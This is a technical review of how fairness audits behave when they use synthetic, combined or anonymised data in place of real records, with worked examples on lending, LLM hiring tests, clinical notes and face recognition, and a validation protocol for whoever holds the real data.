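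The study compared the synthetic-data method with using the real test set alone on five medical and financial datasets, treating a much larger set of unseen real records as the truth. On Adult, for example, the test set had about 2,100 people and the reference set about 19,600. For groups defined by two traits, the average error in the estimated performance was 11.9 with synthetic records and 20.3 with real ones. The study excluded groups with fewer than 100 records, so the result doesn't cover the smallest groups.

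The size of the error depended heavily on the generator. In a comparison by racial group, estimates based on two other neural-network generators were wrong by 16 to 38 points. CTGAN's were wrong by 3 points or less for four of the five groups, but by 17.6 points for the second largest, which made up 9% of the data. If the test set was the one from Adult, it had about 190 real members of that group, and an estimate from their records alone would typically be wrong by about 2 points. The 17.6 may be a misprint, but if it is right, the synthetic records gave a far larger error than the real ones they came from typically would.

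Real records generally give a better estimate of the model's accuracy on a group once their sampling error is smaller than the generator's error. Suppose the model classifies 85% of a group correctly and the generator's estimate is wrong by 5 points. The standard error of an estimate from n real records is √(0.85 × 0.15 / n), which falls below 5 points once n is above about 50. If the generator's estimate is wrong by 10 points, 13 real records are enough. Van Breugel and colleagues accept that their method is unnecessary for large groups and may fail when there are only a handful of real records.

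The method also assumes that the small group resembles everyone else. An audit tests whether the model works differently for that group, but a generator that relies on majority data tends to make the two groups look alike. The method is therefore most likely to mislead when the small group differs from the majority.

Van Breugel and colleagues estimate uncertainty by fitting several generators with different random starting points and reporting the spread of the results. With five or ten generators, the intervals were narrower than ordinary bootstrap intervals and contained the true value more often. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) also recommends using several generators, because results from a single synthetic dataset are biased and vary a lot. The spread can't reveal a mistake that all the generators share, such as copying the majority's pattern.

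Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, compared synthetic patients with small real test sets for estimating a model's AUC. They used intensive-care records and 32 groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. They split each group's real patients into a reference set (80%) and a small test set (20%), then measured the AUC on both and on synthetic patients. Synthetic patients from the best generator gave an AUC closer to the reference than the small test set did in 72% to 84% of the groups. For two weaker generators, the figure was 44% to 72%.

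The generators had learned from all the patients in each group, including the reference set, while the small real test set contained only a fifth of them. The comparison therefore applies to a hospital that can train a generator on all its records but share only a fifth of them. It doesn't show that synthetic records add anything to the real ones they came from. Ibrahim and colleagues also added no formal privacy protection, and their average errors were still large for comparing groups. For predictions of death in one of the two databases, the average error in the AUC was 0.081 with synthetic patients and 0.142 with the small real set, so a measured gap of 0.1 between two groups could easily be due to error.

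Both studies require somebody to hold the real records and fit the generator to them. An auditor who has those records can test the method against them. If the data holder has them, it can give the auditor noisy counts of the model's decisions on the group's real members, which avoids the generator's errors.

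## Combining datasets when the protected group is not recorded

Some companies never record which protected group each person belongs to, so an auditor cannot compare groups even with all of their real records. US law, for example, generally bars lenders from asking about race except for mortgages. A bank's car-loan file therefore has occupations and loan decisions but not race, while a census has occupations and race. The auditor can use the shared occupation column to build a synthetic file with all three.

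### Joining two files through a shared column

Suppose a bank has 2,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 are managers and 1,000 are drivers. It approved 60% of the managers and 30% of the drivers. According to the census, 90% of managers and 10% of drivers belong to group A, and the rest belong to group B. The auditor makes each synthetic person in three steps.

1. Draw an occupation, in the proportions of the bank's file.
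2. Draw a decision, using the bank's approval rate for that occupation.
3. Draw a group, using the census share for that occupation and ignoring the decision.

The third step assumes that group and decision are unrelated among people with the same occupation. The table's middle column shows the resulting file, and the other two columns show the most extreme files that still match the bank's approval rates and the census shares exactly.

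| | Smallest gap | Unrelated within occupation | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers in A approved (of 900) | 500 | 540 | 600 |
| Managers in B approved (of 100) | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Drivers in A approved (of 100) | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Drivers in B approved (of 900) | 300 | 270 | 200 |
| Approval rates, A and B | 50%, 40% | 57%, 33% | 70%, 20% |
| Selection-rate gap (A minus B) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

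The synthetic file gives a gap of 0.24, but the two sources are consistent with any gap from 0.10 to 0.50. The 0.24 is the product of the 0.8 gap between groups in the share of managers and the 0.3 gap in approval rates between managers and non-managers. The same thing happens when a generator links group and outcome only through a third attribute. In that case, the generator could have measured the table linking group and outcome directly, but here nobody has that table.

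The assumption hides any difference in treatment between groups within the same occupation. If the bank refused all 100 managers in group B and approved 600 of the 900 in group A, the synthetic file would still show a 60% approval rate for both. Generating more synthetic records would not help, because every file built this way shows equal treatment within each occupation.

### Bounds instead of a single figure

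Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that when only one of two datasets records the protected group, combining them generally cannot determine the gap between groups, even with unlimited data. They derived the narrowest range containing every gap compatible with both datasets.

For two groups, the calculation is simple. Within an occupation, the number of approved people from group A can't exceed the number of approvals or the number of people in A. It also can't be lower than the number of approvals minus the number of people in B. As shares of the people with occupation z, this is

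max(0, P(Ŷ=1 ∣ z) + P(A ∣ z) − 1) ≤ P(Ŷ=1, A ∣ z) ≤ min(P(Ŷ=1 ∣ z), P(A ∣ z)).

Taking the lower limit in every occupation gives the smallest gap, and taking the upper limit gives the largest. If the company's file also has true outcomes, similar formulas give bounds for the true-positive-rate gap. Kallus and colleagues provide confidence intervals for the ends of the range, since the auditor estimates the rates from samples.

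The width of the range depends on how well the shared column predicts the group or the decision, as variations on the bank example show.

| Share of A among managers, drivers | Approval rate for managers, drivers | Range of possible gaps | Gap if unrelated within occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 60%, 30% | −0.70 to 0.70 | 0 |
| 90%, 10% | 60%, 30% | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 99%, 1% | 60%, 30% | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.29 |
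| 90%, 10% | 100%, 0% | exactly 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the synthetic file would show perfect parity, although the data are consistent with a gap of 70 points in either direction. In the last row, occupation fully determines the decision, so no further assumption is needed.

Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, where applicants had reported their own race. They hid the race of 14,903 applicants and used county, income or both as the shared columns. The ranges all contained the true gap in approval rates, but they were wide, and adding income to county barely narrowed them. None ruled out a gap of zero, so an auditor with these files could not have shown that any group was worse off.

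Their other test used records of 4,891 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner that is hard to dose, and a model that recommends a high or a low dose. The shared columns were better in this test because they were genetic variants related to both race and the right dose. The bounds showed that the model correctly recommended a high dose to Asian patients less often than to other patients. Adding the patients' other medicines narrowed the ranges enough to show a higher true-positive rate for Black patients than for everyone else combined. The comparison between Black and white patients remained unclear in every version.

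If the range excludes zero, there is a disparity, and no assumption about the missing link between group and outcome is needed to show it, as long as the group shares are right for the company's own applicants.

### Names and addresses as the shared columns

US auditors often estimate race from surname and address. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), starts with the racial make-up of people who share a person's surname and adjusts it for where that person lives. Suppose 60% of people with a surname are white and 40% are Black, and the person's neighbourhood holds four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The weights are then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, which gives a 27% probability that the person is white and a 73% probability that they are Black.

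The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used BISG in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, which settled for $98 million. LinkedIn also uses it to measure fairness by race. Osoba and colleagues list its known weaknesses, including lower accuracy at some ages and narrow racial categories, and say that it still needs to be calibrated for LinkedIn's members.

Even when the probabilities of group membership are perfectly accurate, the estimated gap between groups can depend on the method auditors use. In the bank example, with occupation in place of name and address, three common methods give three different estimates.

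| Method | Assumption | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count each person partly in each group, by probability | Decision and group are unrelated among people with the same shared value | 0.24 |
| Put each person in the likelier group | The labels are correct, or the errors don't matter | 0.30 |
| Find the group approval rates that best explain the approval rate at each shared value | The shared value affects the decision only through group | 0.375 |

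For the last method, the auditor solves 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.6 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.3 for the approval rates a and b, which gives about 64% for A and 26% for B. All three gaps lie between 0.10 and 0.50, and the auditor can't tell from the two files which is right.

The third assumption makes no sense for occupation, because a bank considers the jobs of applicants of any race. It is more plausible for surnames, since a lender has little reason to treat two Black applicants differently because one is called Smith and the other Washington. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), who work at the company Stratyfy, recommend leaving out the address in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, because it is related to income and so to approval. In their partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, this method, with race probabilities adjusted for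 income, cut the typical error in the Black–white approval ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. The gain comes from changing both the method and the probabilities.

The method used to estimate race can change the result of a real audit. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of small-business loans in which the gap in approval rates was 1.4 points using partial counting with BISG and 2.3 points when race was estimated from photographs.

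In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to average car insurance prices in their postal areas. They found that using race inferred from names and addresses instead could make a disparity look smaller or larger. Wrong labels mix people from different groups, which pulls the groups' average prices together. But the labelling errors also varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, which are related to prices, and this could push the averages apart. Xin and colleagues warn that high overall accuracy in guessing race does not prevent either problem.

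### Eighteen combined files tested against real records

*Beyond Internal Data*, by Ramineni, Rahmani, Yilmaz and Barber, tested joined files where the right answer was known. The team used Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, and kept 30% of each as a real test set. They split the rest by column into an "internal" file, like a company's, and an "external" file with the protected attributes. The two files shared one column, which was relationship or marital status for Adult, a general or a violence risk score for COMPAS, and property or housing for German Credit.

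They joined each pair of files in three ways. The first assumed that the two files' other columns are independent of each other within each value of the shared column, as in the bank example. The second kept one file's rows unchanged and added the other file's columns under the same assumption. The third assumed that each person belongs to one of several hidden types and that all columns are independent within a type. With three datasets, two choices of shared column for each and three methods, they produced eighteen synthetic test sets.

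The team then trained decision trees on the internal files and compared their fairness metrics on the synthetic and real test sets. For each dataset, the table gives the range of errors over the six synthetic sets. It also gives the error from a file whose columns are all unrelated to one another, which should show almost no disparity whatever the true disparity is.

| Dataset and attribute | Disparate impact ratio, joined files | Disparate impact ratio, unrelated columns | Average odds gap, joined files | Average odds gap, unrelated columns |
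|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.063–0.144 | 0.390 | 0.003–0.013 | 0.021 |
| Adult, sex | 0.002–0.162 | 0.669 | 0.010–0.069 | 0.070 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.000–0.057 | 0.211 | 0.000–0.039 | 0.134 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.016–0.079 | 0.138 | 0.009–0.040 | 0.072 |
| German Credit, age | 0.170–0.218 | 0.195 | 0.106–0.150 | 0.139 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.015–0.068 | 0.024 | 0.005–0.048 | 0.007 |

The joined files did well on COMPAS and mostly well on Adult. A rival did clearly better only on the ratio for race on Adult, where CTGAN, which had learned from the complete records, had an error of 0.003. The joined files' errors would probably not have changed the verdict, though. The error of 0.390 with unrelated columns implies a real ratio of about 0.6, so even an error of 0.144 would leave the estimated ratio below the 0.8 warning line.

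On German Credit, joining the files was hardly better than treating all columns as unrelated. The real ratio for age must be near 0.8 or 1.2, and the joined files missed it by about 0.2. Some of this error may be due to chance, because the test set had only 300 records, about 57 of them for people aged 25 or younger. The hidden-type method also failed on one Adult metric, the true-positive-rate gap between the sexes. Its errors were 0.134 and 0.148, about twice the error from treating all columns as unrelated.

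### Why the method worked there

Three features of the experiment made the task easier than a real audit.

The shared columns were unusually informative. The best COMPAS result, errors of 0.000 for race, came from the files that shared the general risk score. That score summarises much of the information needed to predict reoffending, and no census records it. When the files shared the violence score instead, the same method had errors of 0.057 in the ratio and 0.039 in the average odds gap. For Adult, marital status is available in a census and closely related to both sex and income. Housing and property, the shared columns for German Credit, are probably much less informative about age or the model's decisions.

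The decision trees never used the protected attributes. A model without access to an applicant's group can't refuse all the managers in group B while approving those in group A with the same savings and credit history. Group and decision can still be related within an occupation if managers in B have lower savings on average, but the extreme cases in the bank example become unlikely. An auditor checking whether a bank's staff or model uses race directly can't assume that the decisions were made without it.

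Both files also came from the same people, whereas a bank's customers differ from the people in a census.

Ramineni and colleagues checked whether the synthetic files preserved the relationship between race and outcome, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match. The score for race and income on Adult was close to zero, at 0.002, but the file with unrelated columns also scored low, at 0.005, despite an error of 0.390 in the disparate impact ratio. Only 14% of the people in Adult are non-white, so errors in their records barely affect a score for the whole file.

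A follow-up by the same team, also titled *Beyond Internal Data*, replaced the single joined file with every file that the two sources allow. The researchers invented 1,000 populations with three yes/no columns and gave each one a model and 25 pairs of source files. For each pair, they tried up to 10,000 ways of joining the files. The resulting range of gaps always contained the true gap, but it was 0.57 wide on average, which is often too wide to show which group is worse off.

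Averaged over all the cases, the mean of the possible gaps differed from the true gap by only 0.002. But the standard deviation of the difference was 0.15, so the estimate for a single company could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points.

On a simplified version of the Adult dataset, every possible joined file gave a disparate impact ratio for sex below 0.8, so an auditor could have reported a disparity without choosing among the files. Trying every combination becomes impossible with more columns, as the team calculates that five yes/no columns could need 10³⁶. A company can avoid most of this work by running its model on its own records first. If the model gives fixed yes/no decisions, only the group, the decision and the shared columns matter, and the formula from Kallus and colleagues gives the range directly.

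### Borrowing another population

The auditor may also have complete records, including the protected group, for people who are not the company's customers. Running the model on these records avoids any assumption about how the protected group relates to the other variables, but the measured gap between groups then describes those people rather than the company's customers.

In their P2NIA paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that the error can grow in direct proportion to the difference between the two populations, by constructing a case in which the error equals the total variation distance between them. This distance is the share of people the auditor would have to replace to turn one population into the other.

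1. People have a protected attribute, split evenly between groups A and B, and a trait that none of the company's real customers has.
2. The model approves half of the people without the trait, regardless of group. Among people with the trait, it approves everyone in A and nobody in B.
3. The real selection-rate gap is therefore zero.
4. The auditor's population is the same, except that 10% of each group has the trait. The model approves 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55% of group A and 0.9 × 50% = 45% of group B.

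The distance between the populations and the false gap are both 0.10. The proof shows that a mismatch can cause an error this large, not that it always does. The auditor would find no gap if the model treated people with the trait as fairly as everyone else. Replacing 10% of a group can change its selection rate by at most 10 points, so the error in the gap can't exceed the sum of the distances for groups A and B. That limit is 20 points here, twice the error in the example.

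Their test of the Californian income model had an average error of 0.13 on people from other states, which shows that ordinary differences between places can matter. The real gap was only 0.01, and they measured gaps without a sign, so the average estimate must have been about 0.14. An auditor who treats a gap above 0.1 as a disparity would often have raised a false alarm. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues allow gaps of up to 0.2, and even then data from six states (Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho and Utah) would have led to the wrong conclusion.

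A joined file has the same weakness if the census shares don't match those among the company's customers. Kallus and colleagues note that their bounds remain valid if the two files have different proportions of managers and drivers, as long as group A's share of each occupation is the same in both. The shares may differ, because people who apply to a particular bank are not a random sample of their occupation.

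In the bank example, suppose that group A makes up 90% of managers in the census but only 80% of the managers who applied. The true range then runs from −0.01 to 0.60 instead of 0.10 to 0.50, so the auditor can no longer be sure that group A has the higher approval rate. The follow-up by Ramineni and colleagues found that mismatches hardly changed the average error or the width of the range, but it averaged over thousands of random populations. In a single audit, a modest mismatch can invalidate a finding, as it does here. An auditor can check for this by repeating the calculation with several plausible shares. In this example, the finding that the bank favours group A holds if A makes up at least about 81% of the managers who applied and the share among drivers is right.

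## Audits of language and image models on invented or de-identified inputs

Auditors of language and image models often run the live model on invented CVs, chatbot questions or faces instead of real records. Because a baseline audit would test the same model, any error comes from differences between the invented inputs and the ones the model receives in use. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that queries that don't represent the people a language model serves can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is.

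### What a paired test measures

In most audits of hiring models, the auditor copies a CV, changes the name and checks whether the model's answer changes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the method to studies in which researchers sent employers matched fictitious applications with distinctively white or Black names and compared the callback rates.

Pairing removes differences in qualifications, so it measures something narrower than the selection-rate gap. Suppose a model invites half of the applicants with unbroken careers and nobody with a career break. If 30% of women and 10% of men have had a break, the model invites 35% of the women and 45% of the men. Changing the name on a CV doesn't affect the decision, so the paired test finds no gap. Now suppose the model also invites women 10 percentage points more often than men with the same CV. The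 paired test then finds a 10-point gap, although the model invites 45% of each sex.

The same survey cites a 2018 report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". A test that only swapped names would not have triggered that penalty.

### Simple prompts and realistic ones

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether a model that looks fair in a simple prompt stays fair in a more realistic one. Their material included 111 real CVs from IT applicants, with the names changed to signal race and sex. They asked each model whether to interview the candidate, and every prompt told the model not to discriminate. The realistic prompts added a company's name, location and culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

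| Prompt | Models | Black–white gap in interview rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Four open models | Below about 2 points |
| With company details | The same four | Up to 11 points |
| With Meta's details, yes/no answer | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points |
| The same, with reasoning before the answer | The same three | No measurable gap |
| Reasoning plus the top-10% rule | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet | The gap returned |

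Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An auditor who used only the simple prompt would have missed it. But the realistic prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, and the names were invented. The study therefore compares two artificial settings and can't show which is closer to a real employer's results.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran the same paired-CV test on 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs for each, and found that the racial gap reversed direction between model generations.

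Earlier evidence on template tests is also discouraging. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three template tests of gender bias with three writing tasks. One template asks who "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. For the writing tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises about people in 40 occupations, and the researchers counted the pronouns.

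Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three template tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of writing task and metric, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results were also inconsistent across the writing tasks. Three models are a small sample, but the result doesn't support using template tests to rank models by fairness. The researchers wrote the prompts for the writing tasks themselves, so this comparison doesn't involve real users either.

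### Names compared with real conversations

A name is only one way for a model to learn about a user. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled race and sex in four ways:

- a first name
- an explicit label, such as "Black male"
- for race only, a rewrite of the question in African American English
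- an earlier conversation that a real American user had with a chatbot

They attached these signals to questions about health, salaries and the law and sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The right answer never depended on race or sex.

The three topics and three models make nine combinations. In eight of them for race and eight for sex, at least two signals gave gaps in opposite directions, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. The researchers took the direction that most signals agreed on as the reference. Audits using a single signal gave a different direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex. Names rarely differed from the majority, but for race, dialect did so in six of the nine combinations and real conversations in five.

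These percentages show that an audit using names and one using real conversations can give different results about which groups are disadvantaged. They don't measure how often an audit is wrong about real users, because the majority of the signals may be wrong too.

The models often failed to infer the user's race from the prompt. Asked to guess it, Llama 3.1 answered "Black" for 5% to 11% of the prompts with Black-associated names, and GPT-5.2 for 9% to 36%. With real conversations from Black users, every model did so less than 2% of the time. The answers still changed, because real conversations and dialect also change a prompt's length, vocabulary and subject. Reading difficulty helped to predict the answers in all nine combinations. An audit that only swaps names leaves out these differences, which may well exist between real groups of users.

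Asking a language model to write the inputs creates a different risk. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated survey respondents from four models with real ones. The simulated answers greatly overstated how well identity predicts people's opinions, and showed splits between groups that real people don't show. If an auditor's invented users exaggerate group differences in the same way, the audit could falsely report unfairness.

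*Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) tests search systems with both machine-written and real queries. The machine-written queries come in matched pairs but may contain artefacts that inflate the measured bias. The real queries have no such artefacts, but different groups ask about different things. The study therefore relies on results that appear with both sets.

### Why removing names is not enough

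Names are only one of many clues to a person's group. Suppose three details are each twice as common on men's CVs as on women's, and occur independently within each sex. If half the applicants are men, a CV with all three details is eight times as likely to come from a man as from a woman, so the probability that it is a man's is 89%.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured this with invented CVs for jobs in Singapore. They had a language model write 100 CVs without names, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two sexes to make 4,000 variants with identical qualifications. The table shows how well Gemini 3 Flash identified the intended group, scored by F1, where 1 is perfect.

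| Details on the CV | Ethnicity | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The 18 models Tan and colleagues tested also scored the best- and worst-placed groups 6 to 7 percentage points apart on average, with Chinese men usually at the top and Indian and Malay candidates towards the bottom. They deliberately chose stereotypical details, which give stronger clues than real CVs usually do, and say that the results don't estimate real-world discrimination.

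Karvonen and Marks found the same effect when they added a single line to anonymised CVs, giving membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly white ones.

An auditor who receives CVs without names needs to know what information the live model receives. If the employer also removes names before scoring, the redacted CVs are the right input, though scores can still differ between groups. If the live model receives full CVs, the audit will miss any effect of names on its scores. Removing languages and hobbies would hide their effects too.

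### The missing comparison with real CVs

No published study appears to have tested the same hiring model on invented CVs and on real applicants' CVs with recorded demographic groups, then compared the gaps between groups. One reason is that outsiders lack the data. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, notes that auditors have no large collection of CVs with a known correct ranking that developers haven't already used for training.

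Some researchers try to make the invented CVs more realistic instead. In *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025) modelled 1,730 CVs on real ones that people had donated. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,800 CVs from population statistics, so that qualifications and other traits vary between groups as they do among real people. They then split each gap into a part that passes through job-relevant qualifications and a part that passes through stand-ins for the protected attribute. Testing eight models this way, they found five patterns of discrimination that were not visible in the overall gap. A model could have two opposite effects that cancel out, as in the career-break example. Audits with these CVs come closer to measuring a selection-rate gap than name swaps do, but their accuracy depends on how well the statistics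 describe the people who apply for a particular job.

### Clinical notes

Medical notes contain names, places and dates, so hospitals can rarely share the originals. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on notes from the MIMIC-III hospital database, then prompted it with diagnosis codes and the patient's ethnicity and sex to write new ones. They trained classifiers on either real or synthetic notes to assign the ten most common diagnosis codes, and tested them all on real notes.

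The table shows two measures of unequal performance. The first adds up how far each group's rate of missed diagnoses is from the overall rate. The second is an equalized odds measure. Both are zero when the model performs equally well for all groups.

| Training notes | Missed diagnoses, race and ethnicity | Equalized odds, race and ethnicity | Missed diagnoses, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
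| Synthetic, no formal privacy | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Classifiers trained on private synthetic notes performed less equally across racial and ethnic groups than those trained on real notes, and were much less accurate. Their average F1 score over the ten codes was 0.40, compared with 0.67 for real notes. The study measures the effect of training on synthetic notes rather than auditing with them, because each classifier was newly trained and then tested on real notes.

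The "real" notes in this study are also de-identified. MIMIC-III replaces names and places with placeholders, so an audit on MIMIC-style notes can't detect whether a hospital's model reacts to surnames. No study appears to have audited the same clinical language model on both original notes and de-identified or synthetic versions.

### Generated faces

The most direct comparison is in face recognition. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) generated images of 4,991 invented people from 18 ancestry groups, in the form of passport photos, everyday scenes, poor-quality security-camera stills and simulated video. Eight recognition systems, including a commercial one used in forensic work, compared pairs of images. The main measure was the false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that a system accepts as the same person.

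The groups hardly differed on passport photos but differed widely on the camera images. Geradts checked this pattern on three sets of real photographs. The table shows each group's false match rate relative to the average group, or to the median group for FairFace.

| Group | Generated, camera images | FairFace (real) | BFW (real) | RFW (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian (generated: South Asian) | 2–3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
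| Black (generated: Afro-Caribbean) | 2–3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| White (generated: European) | Close to 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Geradts concludes that generated faces reliably show the direction of the bias but not its size. The table supports this for white and Indian faces, but less well for Black faces, whose rate was two to three times the average on generated images, about average on FairFace and below average on BFW. The categories and image quality differ between the datasets, but an auditor using only the generated faces would have ranked Black people among the worst affected, and the BFW results do not support that ranking.

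The size of the difference between groups also depended on the software that made the faces. Forensic laboratories convert a face recognition score into a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the score is if both pictures show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts measured how much using one conversion for everybody favours some groups over others. For the same 1,008 descriptions, the most overstated and most understated groups differed by a factor of 5 to 9 with one image generator and 2 to 3 with another. On real faces, the factor was 6 to 15 in the BFW dataset and about 2 in the RFW dataset.

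If a generator makes the members of one group look too alike, a recognition system will confuse them more often, which can cause a false alarm in a fairness audit. With one generator, Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African faces as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones.

The audit's settings also affected the results. At its default setting, the commercial system found no face in 22% of the images. Most of these were camera pictures with small faces, where the gaps were largest. Lowering the minimum face size cut the share to 3.3%.

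*VIGNETTE* (2025) compared how models that answer questions about images respond to generated and real photographs. Five models chose between two people pictured side by side for a role related to cooking or programming. Across 100 comparisons, the share of times a model chose a given group differed between real and generated pictures by 2.9 percentage points on average, but the largest difference was 50 points.

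This agreement is probably too close to be real. For four of the five models, 60 of the 80 pairs of figures match to within 0.01 points. Each figure appears to be based on 48 choices. If so, two separate sets of pictures would give exactly the same figure only about one time in ten, even if the model treated both sets alike. The tables may contain copied values, so they are weak evidence that generated photographs give the same result as real ones.

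A compromise is to edit real photographs. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes only the face, which avoids many of the artefacts of a fully generated image, although the edited face is still artificial.

### Blurred and replaced faces

Anonymising real photographs can change the features an audit depends on. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (2026) reports that existing methods often distort shadows and shift skin tones. In *Latent Diffusion Models for Attribute-Preserving Image Anonymization* (2024), two methods that replace the face preserved ethnicity less well than the paper's own method. If a model makes more errors on darker skin and anonymisation lightens that skin, the audit will understate the gap in error rates.

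Blurring can also affect groups differently. *Fairly Private* (2023) tested how well classifiers could recognise people in blurred and pixelated pictures. The classifiers did best on white people and on women, and the gaps were smaller with pixelation than with blurring. *FairDeFace* (2025) measures how often face detectors still find a face in each group after anonymisation, and notes that biases in the detectors can affect the result.

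Neither study compares a fixed model's error gap on original photographs with its gap on anonymised copies of those photographs, and no published study appears to have done so. A data holder, who has both versions, could easily run the model on each.

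## Testing a substitute, and when the law allows real sensitive data

Nobody can tell from a synthetic or anonymised file alone whether it has kept the gaps between groups. Someone with the real records has to run the same audit on the real data and the substitute, and count how often the verdicts differ. This can be the company that holds the records or a trusted third party, such as a statistics office.

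### A test for the holder of the real records

1. Before making any substitute data, the tester writes down the metrics and their formulas, the groups to compare and the size of gap that counts as a disparity. This prevents anyone from later choosing a threshold at which the two audits happen to agree.
2. The tester runs the baseline audit on the real records and calculates a 95% interval for each gap. If the whole interval lies beyond the threshold, there is a disparity. If the whole interval lies within the threshold, there is none. Any other comparison is unclear, and the tester leaves it out of the error counts.
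3. The tester makes about 200 substitutes with identical settings and repeats the audit on each. A few files are not enough, because generators and privacy noise are random. If 20 files produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. With 200 files, the limit is 1.5%.
4. The tester counts the missed disparities, false alarms and reversed findings. For comparison, the tester does the same with 200 real samples of the same size, drawn with replacement from the real records, which shows how many errors come from chance alone.
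5. The tester changes the model so that it produces a gap of known size, then checks how much of that gap appears in the substitutes.
6. The tester publishes the settings and the error rates.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender has 8,000 real records, half from group A and half from group B, and treats any gap in approval rates above 5 percentage points as a disparity. Its lending model approves 42% of group A and 50% of group B. The lender makes 200 synthetic datasets of 8,000 records each and runs the model on all of them. The results in the table are invented.

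| Comparison | Real gap (95% interval) | Real verdict | Errors in 200 synthetic files | Errors in 200 real samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A minus B | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.06) | Disparity | 142 missed, 0 reversed | 1 missed |
| True-positive rate, A minus B | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.02) | No disparity | 14 false alarms | 0 |
| Selection rate, over-60s minus others | −0.07 (−0.10 to −0.03) | Unclear | Not counted | Not counted |
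| Selection rate, A minus B, with a planted gap | −0.16 (−0.18 to −0.14) | Disparity | 0 missed, 0 reversed | 0 |

The synthetic files missed the lender's real disparity 71% of the time, and almost none of those errors were due to chance. The selection-rate gap in these files averages −0.043, with a standard deviation of 0.013, so in most of them the gap is just too small to meet the threshold.

For the last row, the lender plants a gap by adding a rule that refuses anyone who rents their home and has moved in the past two years, since more people in group A do both. A rule that refused members of group A outright would be a poor test, because every synthetic file has a column for group and the rule would produce much the same gap in all of them.

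| Share of each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rents | 40% | 20% |
| Moved recently | 40% | 20% |
| Both, real records | 30% | 10% |
| Both, synthetic records | 16% | 4% |

The original model approves 40% of the people with both traits in each group. In the real records, the new rule therefore lowers group A's selection rate by 12 points and group B's by 4, which widens the gap by 8 points. The generator preserves the share of renters and the share of recent movers in each group, but not the tendency of renters to move more often. In the synthetic records, the rule lowers the rates by 6.4 and 1.6 points, which widens the gap by 4.8 points, about 60% of the planted gap.

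All 200 files still show a disparity after the change, because the average gap in them is now −0.091. The lender can repeat the test with milder and harsher rules to find the smallest gap that the files reliably reveal. If the files keep about 55% of any gap, the real gap has to reach about 0.13 before 95% of the files show a disparity. An auditor who finds no disparity in one of these files can therefore rule out a gap well above 0.13, but not a gap of 0.08.

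The lender should publish the name and version of the generator, the privacy budget, the columns and tables it stored, the number of real records in each group, the thresholds and the error counts. It should also give the auditor a new file made with the same settings, because it could otherwise pick whichever of the 200 test files has the smallest gap.

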